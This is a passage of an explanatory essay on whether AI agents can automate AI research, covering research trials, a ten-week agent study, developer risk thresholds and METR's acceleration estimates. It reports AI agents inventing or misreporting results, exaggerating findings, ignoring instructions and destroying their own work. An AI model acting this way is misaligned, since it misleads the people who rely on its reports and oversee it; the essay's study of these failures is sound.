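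The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI can't rule out that this helped. But agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild others they showed signs of having memorized.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced the benchmark, objected that most of the programs are collections of small standard functions, which an agent can write one at a time. The objection seems largely right. An agent working on gotree can pick one failing test, make it pass and rerun the tests, and a mistake shows up as a mismatch with the original. In the calculation above, q is close to 1 for everything the visible tests cover. The four Opus 5.5 agents that spent 104 hours turning a raw language model into an assistant also had a score to work toward. Agents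 can work for days when an external check, such as a test or a score, keeps exposing their mistakes.

### Six days on an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a fixed target, using a method they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet published, so the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The original authors then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

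The more common way to grade open-ended work by AI is to submit it for blind peer review, which is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that people can control individually by changing the model's parameters. The other, from the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as clinical or financial records. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from their reference data, so the agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy drops and ignores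 harmless changes in the data.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had its own computer, web access, GPU credit and $3,000 in API credit for the model's tokens. It had five days to work, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a helper agent that saw only the paper and a NeurIPS review form.

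The authors who reviewed the two papers rejected both. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper scored 1 ("Strong Reject"), and both reviewers were confident in their grades. The agents' first ideas were fine, and both reviewers thought these ideas resembled their own early approaches. The literature reviews also impressed them.

The engineering also went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by email and produced complete papers. In the TabPFN project, four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. The main agent caught all five cases in which helper agents invented or misreported results. The only fault that people had to fix was a bug in OpenClaw itself. Before the trials, 9 of 11 colleagues who answered a survey question about likely failures had expected the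 agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

### Where the two projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five recurring failures, most of which involve noticing a problem or acting on it.

The agents were poor judges of when they had enough evidence. In the personality project, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. The first method gave some basic positive results, and after five hours the agent dropped the other two. It then studied five hand-picked traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each trait. Since it had trained the model on text full of those words, the measure was partly circular.

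The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen agreed from experience that those signals don't work, so the experiments were probably right, but they didn't support the general claim. An engineer would make the same mistake by trying Muon at three learning rates, seeing it lose to AdamW each time, and reporting that no new optimizer can beat AdamW.

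Criticism didn't help much. The helper agent never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers raised later, including that the failure of six statistics doesn't show that every possible one would fail. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of designing a stronger experiment. One late review of the personality paper criticized a 40-line block of hedging in which the agent argued with imaginary reviewers. David Africa, who reviewed that project, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

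Part of the problem was that the agents gave similar weight to the worst flaws and the many minor ones in the AI reviews. Both agents also relied on the most lenient of the three outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The helper's verdict was usually "Weak Reject", which is milder than the experts' grades and may have made small revisions seem sufficient.

Neither agent backtracked far enough. Both reran experiments and added checks, but neither ever abandoned an approach and restarted the project. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it changed its goal to arguing that a good detector of this kind wasn't possible, and kept that goal to the end. The instructions required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure, which may have pushed it toward a negative result.

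The calculation above assumes that each trial reliably shows whether an approach works. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, so rejecting six approaches in 14 hours may not have been efficient. If a quick experiment misses a working approach 60% of the time, an agent that relies on it will reject most of its good ideas. The agents could have started new helpers that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely used helpers this way.

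They also left most of their money unspent. The agent on the personality project spent just over a third of its API budget, and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both agents checked their remaining time and money often. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents have a poor sense of what they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. In ComputeWise, agents wasted GPU time by running more than the question needed, and here they ran less than it needed. Agents may be bad at judging how much evidence a question requires.

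Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. They were supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a helper judged the exploration sufficient. They acknowledged these rules early in the run and later ignored them. Each agent had credit for one review from the best outside tool, but only one used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

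One likely cause is that a scaffold summarizes an agent's earlier work when its context fills up, and the summary can lose details. The OpenClaw bug also forced the scaffold to reset the TabPFN agent's context 14 times and the other agent's five times. Kirgis and colleagues doubt the resets mattered much, since the two papers were about equally bad. The page-limit failure looks much easier to fix than the others, because a short script could enforce the limit.

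### A second model and the limits of the trials

A better scaffold might have prevented some of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold using logs from two earlier pilot runs. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of the changes seemed to solve the main problems.

They also repeated the TabPFN project with a different model and scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex. If the agent stopped early, a program sent it a fresh review and told it to continue. This fixed the underspending, but the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started to write. Nearly 100 hours of its allotted time went unused.

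The new paper also had experiments that were too small, no original contribution, badly formatted figures and no appendices. It was clearly better in one respect, because the agent found and used a real dataset with a distribution shift, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The agent also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. These caveats don't make the rejections look wrong, since the AI reviewers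 found many of the same faults. But the diagnosis is open to dispute, and the coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just got locked into an early view.

The lack of a human comparison seems more serious, since nobody gave human researchers the same questions and six days. The original authors had months and used far more GPU time, and a person working alone for six days might well have written a paper that also deserved rejection. The unspent budgets suggest that more time would not have made these agents succeed, but the trials can't show how far behind people they were.

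Newer models have since attempted something similar in InnovationEval, the case study in which agents submitted the best of many nearly identical training runs. It tests whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the model has never seen. The technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts by recent leading models achieved 15% of the technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This result doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste, but it covers only one technique.

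AI does better on shorter research tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%. One of the institute's researchers had earlier tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. A good plan isn't enough to finish a project, though. The agents in the six-day trials also began with reasonable plans, but abandoned them within hours.

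### Ten weeks with one agent

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the study with about 150 jobs and 2,400 GPU-hours, ran for more than ten times as long as the six-day trials, with more human help. One agent had to design an image classifier without spatial attention, the mechanism most modern classifiers of this type use to compare different parts of an image. The classifier could compare only its own internal features.

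The agent worked by hill-climbing. It ran one experiment at a time and made one change in each, so a change that lowered accuracy lasted for only one experiment. It logged each experiment's motivation, exact change, expected cost and result, and reread the log at the start of each session. When the log became too long to use, the agent wrote a summary of its findings to read as well. When the researchers briefly removed the log template to save tokens, the agent's decisions got worse. The engineer with the optimizer question will need a similar record by the second week.

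| Image dataset | Changes kept | Accuracy before and after | What people did at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 of 42 | 69.67% to 95.10% | Set the question, the restriction and the working method |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 21 | 95.10% to 96.59% | Gave access to research papers and encouraged changes to the model's code |
| CIFAR-100 | About a third of 32 | 81.34% to 83.37% | Moved to harder data and a larger model, and told the agent to retune its settings |
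| ImageNet | 2 of 18 | 77.65% to 77.91% | Required bolder ideas and listed five example directions |

Progress was uneven. The first change, which added a standard layer, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.41 points, about 80% of the total gain. The agent then reached a plateau. It kept six of the 29 changes from the 14th to the 42nd, and those six raised accuracy by an average of 0.17 points.

Some of the gains it accepted, usually after a single run, were much smaller still, including one of 0.01 points and another of 0.02. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a gain of 0.01 points is one more image classified correctly. Such gains are very likely noise, and the agent's rule for undoing failures couldn't remove the changes later.

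The agent also carried settings from one stage of the project to the next without checking them. Two common training techniques, mixup and label smoothing, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it on CIFAR-100. The agent rechecked them only after people told it to retune at the new scale.

On ImageNet, the agent recognized that it was stuck and wrote in its notes that it should pivot to a "fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another small variation on the current design. It never went back to an earlier design, even during long plateaus. The researchers attribute most of this to their own method, which kept a single best design and undid everything else, leaving no natural way to return to an old branch or develop two in parallel. They attribute some of the caution to the agent, because it retreated to safe ideas each time a bold one failed, even when the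 instructions allowed another bold attempt. The six-day trials support this second explanation, since those agents were free to start over and still didn't.

According to the study, people never chose an experiment, wrote code or interpreted a result, but they steered the project a good deal. They told the agent when it had reached a plateau, gave it new tools and moved it to new datasets. In the last stage, it tried versions of all five directions on their list. The intervention that ended the first plateau also changed what the agent attempted, and the share of its experiments that altered the model's code rose from 5% to 76%. Someone also spent one to two hours a day watching for problems while the project was active, which could total up to 140 hours over ten weeks. Early on, the agent sometimes mistook queued jobs for running ones, and it twice tried to train a model on the cluster's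 login machine.

The study covers one agent on one problem, and people often changed several things at once, so it can't show which intervention ended the first plateau. It also has no human comparison. A researcher with the same 42 experiments might have left that plateau after ten failures or kept adjusting settings for as long as the agent did.

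## What AI developers use beyond bug-fixing scores

AI companies decide before each release whether a new model creates a serious risk, so they can't wait for a ten-week study with a proper human comparison. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to help with such decisions. In 2024 its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking the most serious risks from its models, had a Model Autonomy category. OpenAI treated the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided as a key part of that category's Medium level, and used SWE-bench as one of several tests for it.

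This purpose explains why OpenAI put so much effort into dealing with unfair tasks. A task that nobody can solve makes a model look less autonomous than it is, and in a risk assessment, underestimating autonomy is more dangerous than overestimating it. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark, less than half its score on the Verified set. A poor scaffold also makes a model look less capable than it is. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier version, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one.

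OpenAI also warned that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of the Medium level and that other tests had to supplement it. The company did not present the score as evidence that a model could do AI research.

The framework has since changed, and its April 2025 version has a category called AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is equivalent to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. An agent that resolves GitHub issues perfectly would do part of the research engineer's job. But both levels depend on a model's effect on research as a whole, which a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues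 can't measure.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers the risk that AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for AI research among the recent changes to the policy.

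In the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says a model can cross this threshold in either of two ways. The first is that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace that it can attribute to AI.

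Substitution is such a high bar that Anthropic would not have reached it even if agents did 95% of the work and a few senior people did the rest, although research could by then be many times faster. The acceleration condition covers that case, but Anthropic can apply it only after the pace has risen. The company acknowledges that its indicators lag and that it would struggle to measure a very recent speedup.

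### Why Anthropic dropped its automated tests

Anthropic used to run each new model through a set of automated research tasks and compare the results with those of skilled people. Recent models have exceeded the best human scores on many of these tasks, so Anthropic now gives these results little weight and didn't run the tasks on Mythos 5.1.

A model that fails tests like these clearly can't replace the research staff, because it can't speed up a small training program as well as a skilled researcher. But a model that passes might still be unable to choose a sensible baseline or notice a silent bug, so the tests told Anthropic little once models began passing them. A near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified is inconclusive for the same reason.

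In August, Anthropic still judged the risk from automated research to be low, but with less confidence than in earlier reports. It said this was because its most concrete tests had saturated and there were early signs of possible acceleration. CoBench, the test built from past incidents at the company, has not saturated, but it covers only diagnosis.

### Daily use and a list of faults

The most important evidence on Mythos 5.1 was much less formal and came from Anthropic's staff, who used the model extensively in their own research and engineering before its release. The company concluded that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the more senior staff.

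Daily use can reveal a failure in any of the six skills, because the agent is doing real research engineering. An engineer who gave Mythos 5.1 the optimizer question would find out whether it tunes AdamW as carefully as Muon and whether it still remembers the question in the second week. But people mostly give an agent work they think it can do, so they may not see how it handles other work. They can also miss the most important errors, such as a wrong conclusion in a well-written report. Nobody outside the company can check the users' impressions.

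Anthropic also collects cases where the model fell short of a skilled human researcher. It considers Mythos 5.1's weaknesses smaller than those of some earlier models. The main ones are inaccuracy, including the unchecked guesses and exaggerated claims described earlier, and often ignoring key instructions. The model also makes some clear strategic mistakes, such as repeating an action that isn't working.

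Reckless actions have become less common. Anthropic attributes this partly to better alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) and partly to stronger controls on destructive tools. In the largest group of remaining incidents, the model destroys its own work. In the optimizer project, for example, it could overwrite the logs from the first week.

Most of these faults would not lower a score on SWE-bench Verified. The hidden tests check only the patch, so an agent that falsely reports having tested its fix still gets full credit if the fix works. In a research project, however, the claim is often what the project produces. Fei and colleagues saw much the same faults in AutoResearchEval, where agents could usually write working code but often exaggerated their findings.

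The list has no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether the model ignores instructions in one session out of ten or one out of a thousand. Anthropic also gives no specific cases for Mythos 5.1, although its April system card for Mythos Preview included worked examples. Anthropic says that many of the faults have more to do with behavior than with ability. That could be good news for anyone hoping to automate research, since a model that can verify a claim but doesn't may be easier to improve than one that can't.

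### Asking the staff

For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff on how much more productive the model made them than working with no AI at all. The geometric mean of their answers, which is less affected by a few very large values than an ordinary average, was about 4 times. But Anthropic estimated that the model sped up its overall progress by a factor of less than 2.

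These two figures can both be right. Suppose progress is proportional to LᵝC¹⁻ᵝ, where L is research labor, C is compute for experiments, and β, between 0 and 1, measures how much labor matters. If AI makes labor four times as productive and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 4ᵝ, or about 1.74 times when β = 0.4. The gap between the two figures could come from the chip shortage that Forethought's interviewees described.

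But employees may also have overestimated their productivity. If AI only doubled it and β were 0.8, progress would again be 1.74 times as fast, because 2⁰·⁸ equals 4⁰·⁴. An estimate of overall progress therefore can't show whether the survey was accurate. In its comments on Mythos 5.1, METR wrote that it suspected the fourfold figure was too high, though it had not examined Anthropic's method.

METR had already criticized an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the argument rested mainly on this survey of 16 employees because most of the automated tests were saturated.

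METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. It also found that Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no. The sample size alone is a serious limitation, because if one in six of all employees would answer yes to a question, a random group of 16 would contain no yes about 5% of the time.

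METR's other objection to the survey was that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools are long out of date, and current agents surely do help. But better models don't make people better at estimating how long the work would have taken without AI.

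The review also found a gap in the argument itself, since AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It recommended larger samples, finer answer options, different framing and evidence that would give earlier warning.

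### Measuring the pace

Other internal figures are easier to calculate but harder to interpret. By June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. That shows how much of the "build" part of the job has moved to AI, but not how much faster research goes.

Anthropic measures progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, is set at 130 on this scale. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, slightly above Opus 5 at 160.73 and Mythos 5 at 159.46. Progress is accelerating if the line through successive models' scores gets steeper.

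Mythos Preview scored well above the index's earlier trend in April. Anthropic argued in September that this was a one-time jump and that later models were improving at the old rate from a higher starting point. It is hard to tell a jump from an acceleration this soon. Suppose the index used to rise by 1 point a month and then jumped by 8 points. Progress has accelerated if the index then rises by 2 points a month, but not if it returns to 1. After five months, these two paths are only 5 points apart, while Anthropic's uncertainty range for Mythos 5.1 alone is almost 11 points wide (158.20 to 169.00).

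METR then spent 11 weeks between August and October investigating the question inside Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR studied internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

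The data included unreleased models, which seem to account for much of the difference. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic has at least one such model, "Model 2", which appears to be stronger than its top public models and which it doesn't plan to release. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could reasonably be read as showing a single jump, but not once the internal models are added. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems.

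The estimate is still quite uncertain. The speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that much of the evidence METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of this evidence to avoid helping competitors, so readers have less support for the conclusion than METR did.

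Another, subtler problem is that the index consists of benchmarks, which favor the tasks with clear answers that agents already do best. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at these tasks while their research judgment improves more slowly.

### Whether the threshold has been crossed

METR's central estimate falls just short of the doubling that Anthropic looks for. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a speedup of about 1.8 times. The same calculation gives about 2.5 times at the top of METR's range and 1.08 times at the bottom. There are other ways to divide up the credit, and METR's 80% figure was tentative.

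Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR took a more cautious official position in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

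Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model did not cross the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He calls such assessments "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by its overall impression, though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

Part of the dispute is over the burden of proof. For help with known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to say whether a model passes the threshold, and it treats recent models as though they do. OpenAI followed a similar rule in cybersecurity, where it concluded that it could not rule out critical capabilities. For automated research, Anthropic instead classifies its models as below the threshold because it does not observe a sustained doubling of the pace. With a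 best estimate close to 2 and a range of 1.1 to 2.9, the answer depends largely on which rule is used. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it can measure a doubled pace, unlike a weapons attack, and that METR agrees the risk was low in July.

None of this evidence distinguishes the six skills as clearly as a benchmark distinguishes passing patches from failing ones. The table gives a rough judgment of what each kind of evidence can show.

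| Evidence | Which of the six skills it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-resolution scores | Only the repair at the end of debugging | Somebody has already found and reported the fault |
| Automated research tasks | Tuning experiments and, in part, using compute well | Models have passed the best human scores on many of them |
| CoBench | Finding the cause of a failure | Somebody has already noticed that something is wrong |
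| Daily use and the list of faults | All six | Anthropic publishes no counts, and staff can miss errors |
| Staff surveys | None separately, unless the questions name them | People are poor judges of their own speedup |
| The pace of progress | None separately, only their combined effect | It lags, and other causes can also change it |

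## Which missing skills matter most for judging automation

SWE-bench Verified doesn't test whether a model can give a talk, interview a job candidate or replace a broken disk, and hardly anyone takes this as a sign that AI is far from automating research. Every benchmark leaves out most of a job. An omission is evidence about automation only if three premises hold:

1. Automating AI research requires the skill.
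2. Success at fixing bugs does not bring the skill along.
3. Nothing cheap can replace the skill.

If all three hold, a model can resolve 97% of GitHub issues and still be unable to automate research. If any of them fails, leaving the skill out of the benchmark is fairly harmless. Human teams need readable loss plots, for instance, but a team of agents might not, since an agent can read the numbers directly. Finding the learning rate in an unfamiliar training script is necessary, but an agent that can find a faulty function in sympy can surely do that. Somebody has to restart crashed runs, but a ten-line script can do it.

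"Automating" can mean replacing every researcher or taking over a large part of their work. Whether the premises hold depends on which meaning is used. Full replacement is the simpler case, so it comes first.

### Testing the six skills

The second premise has the most direct evidence, because high bug-fixing scores don't ensure skill even at the rest of software maintenance. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing SWE-bench Verified patches written by recent agents. Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI give some general reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of people, they tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them.

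A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, and the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this pattern. Until about 2025, a better bug-fixing score was therefore a reasonable sign of a better research engineer. That stopped being true near the top of the scale, where Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score less than a point apart but could differ greatly in other skills.

The entries below are judgments based on the tests described so far, and the last column is the most debatable.

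| Skill | Does full replacement need it? | Does bug fixing bring it along? | Can something cheap replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working toward unclear goals | Yes | Partly: agents now cope with missing details, but choosing a goal is a different ability | No, unless people keep choosing the goals |
| Designing experiments | Yes | Partly: models know roughly which experiments a study needs, but pick poor baselines | Often: search can do much of the work if the measure is sound |
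| Debugging training runs | Yes | Partly: the repair is similar, but the search for the cause is much harder | Partly: a trusted program exposes many silent bugs, but a new method has none |
| Managing compute | Yes, while chips are scarce | No: an agent fixing a bug almost never has to ration its hardware | Mostly: a planning scaffold removed most of the waste |
| Reading noisy results | Yes | No: the tests for a patch have almost no noise | Partly: a program can demand more seeds, but not a fair baseline |
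| Keeping a project on course | Yes | No: most issues take minutes | Partly: tests and logs work for projects with a fixed target |

All six skills satisfy the first premise, so the first column doesn't help rank them. They differ mostly in whether a cheap replacement exists.

Wasted compute is the weakest evidence against automation, because a company can write a scaffold that plans runs once and reuse it. The scaffold would probably help less when the next run depends on a result nobody has yet, because deciding what to run is then not a scheduling problem.

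It is harder to judge how much the skill of reading noisy results matters. The formula for the number of runs a comparison needs fits in a few lines of code, so a scaffold could reject any claim based on a single seed. But no formula can check whether the engineer tuned AdamW as carefully as Muon. And in AutoResearchEval, agents often found a serious flaw in their own work and published the result anyway, so they didn't lack statistical knowledge.

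### The case that judgment matters most

Research judgment means deciding what to try, what to believe and when to stop. Every skill in the table requires some of it, so it isn't a separate seventh skill. An engineer uses it to pick the optimizer question over the data question, to doubt a 3% gap and to abandon Muon after the second failed week.

METR and the researchers who ran the six-day trials both identify judgment as the main gap. Mythos 5.1 fell short of experts on METR's open-ended research task, and reviewers rejected both papers from the trials largely because the agents had settled on a narrow claim too early. The same agents did the engineering well in both cases, so improving the engineering skills that bug-fixing benchmarks measure would probably not have saved the projects.

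Judgment may also improve more slowly than other skills because it is hard to train. Severin Field's *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities about AI systems that build better AI systems. Some of them doubted that more training alone would produce creativity, since no answer key shows which hypotheses will prove promising. Even experienced people can't reliably pick the ideas that will change a field.

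The delay in finding out whether a research idea works makes this worse. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. A developer who rewarded a model only for ideas that improved a full-scale run would give it three or four rewards a year, whereas a bug fix can earn a reward within minutes.

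Field's interviewees disagreed about whether this is a lasting obstacle. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected scaling (training with ever more compute and data) to continue to work until AI can match the labor of human researchers. If they are right, AI will gain judgment the same way it learned to fix bugs, only later. The doubters thought AI might need a breakthrough in memory, creativity, taste or the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. These match staying on course, choosing goals and reading noisy results fairly well. Field's examples don't include debugging or managing compute.

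The split partly reflects where people work. Interviewees told Field that researchers who believe in the technology are more likely to join AI companies, that people inside those companies have watched models beat expectations, and that the companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Field did the interviews over the year before August 2026, and AI has since passed some of the milestones the interviewees named.

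### The case that search can replace judgment

An engineer with the judgment to tell in advance that an optimizer won't work can skip the runs that would have shown it. If runs take little enough compute, an agent without that judgment can just try everything.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, Prime Intellect's agents beat the human record after about 10,000 runs. No person could have made that many attempts in two weeks, and the number of attempts can explain the result without assuming that the agents had deep insight into optimizers.

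A much larger piece of evidence appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of modern AI consists of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces, and that developers should compare their models by it. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same held-out code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

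This is what we would expect if agents had begun searching for better training recipes on a large scale. Pretraining loss is well suited to hill-climbing because it is a single number, varies little between seeds, and doesn't take an expert to interpret.

But human researchers may have caused most of the drop. gw points out that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw also says it is basically common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then trained successively larger models with computing power it already had. gw doesn't insist that this is true but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

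A company that releases two years of improvements in one model will show a sudden drop in loss whether people or agents found them. The loss curve would also look the same if agents had written all the code and people had chosen every idea. If loss kept falling at the same rate for another year, that would be harder to explain by a backlog of unreleased improvements, since a backlog runs out.

Pretraining loss also covers only part of the work. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's equivalent curve, which has also been falling. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code, solve science problems and behave as helpful assistants. So even if agents caused the whole drop, that would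 show only that search works on a number everyone already agrees to lower.

### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Agents can make 10,000 runs only if each run is small, so search can replace judgment only to the extent that small runs predict the results of large ones. A simple model shows how much this matters.

Suppose the true effects of possible changes to a training recipe, measured at full size, follow a bell curve whose spread (standard deviation) is one unit. An agent tests N changes in small runs and keeps the one with the best score. If ρ is the correlation between the small-run score and the true effect, the expected true effect of the winner is ρ × m(N) units better than that of the average change. Here m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the same quantity that made the best of 20 useless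 changes look good earlier.

| Correlation between small and full-size results | Best of 20 changes | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If a small model's results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects of changes, an agent that tests 10,000 changes on it does about as well as one that tests 20 with a perfect measure. An engineer who improves the small model enough to raise the correlation to 0.77 can help about as much as a hundredfold increase in runs, from 100 to 10,000.

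The average effect of a change also matters. A random change to a crude recipe might be harmless, but most changes to a recipe that a good team has tuned for years make it worse, and the average one might be two units below zero. The change picked as best from 10,000 at a correlation of 0.5 would then be 1.9 units above that average, which is still slightly worse than changing nothing. This may be why METR warned in a July 2026 note that agents could plausibly solve many "textbook" or "toy" problems well without being able to contribute to highly optimized algorithms at leading companies.

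Retesting helps a lot. Suppose the agent runs the top 20 of its 10,000 changes at full size and keeps the best. At a correlation of 0.5, the winner is now about 3.2 units above the average change instead of 1.9. No team could do 20 full-size runs, so in practice the agent would retest at a few intermediate sizes. Search works only up to the largest size at which the team can run many experiments. Beyond that, someone has to judge which change is likely to work best.

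The model is crude because real ideas may not follow a bell curve and the most valuable ones could be rare outliers. Agents also don't draw ideas at random. METR's apple-picking analogy suggests that an agent soon runs out of the kinds of ideas it can have, after which a larger N adds nothing.

Nobody seems to have published a good general estimate of ρ, and the known cases are mixed. Muon's speed advantage carried over from very small models to much larger ones, though it shrank with size. Learning from human feedback may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2, in which case an agent that searched only at that size would have discarded it.

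Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as an open question for the whole field. If much progress depends on algorithms that work only at new, larger scales, better research labor will achieve less unless training compute grows too. Davidson sees METR's recent work at Anthropic as evidence against such a limit, because METR didn't foresee any bottlenecks. According to Lorica's summary, that finding covers only the next year, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

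The two cases therefore conflict less than they seem to. Search replaces judgment where there is a sound measure and runs take little compute, as in much of the work on optimizers, data mixtures and the speed of training code. Search doesn't choose the measure, and can't check it at scales where runs are too expensive to repeat.

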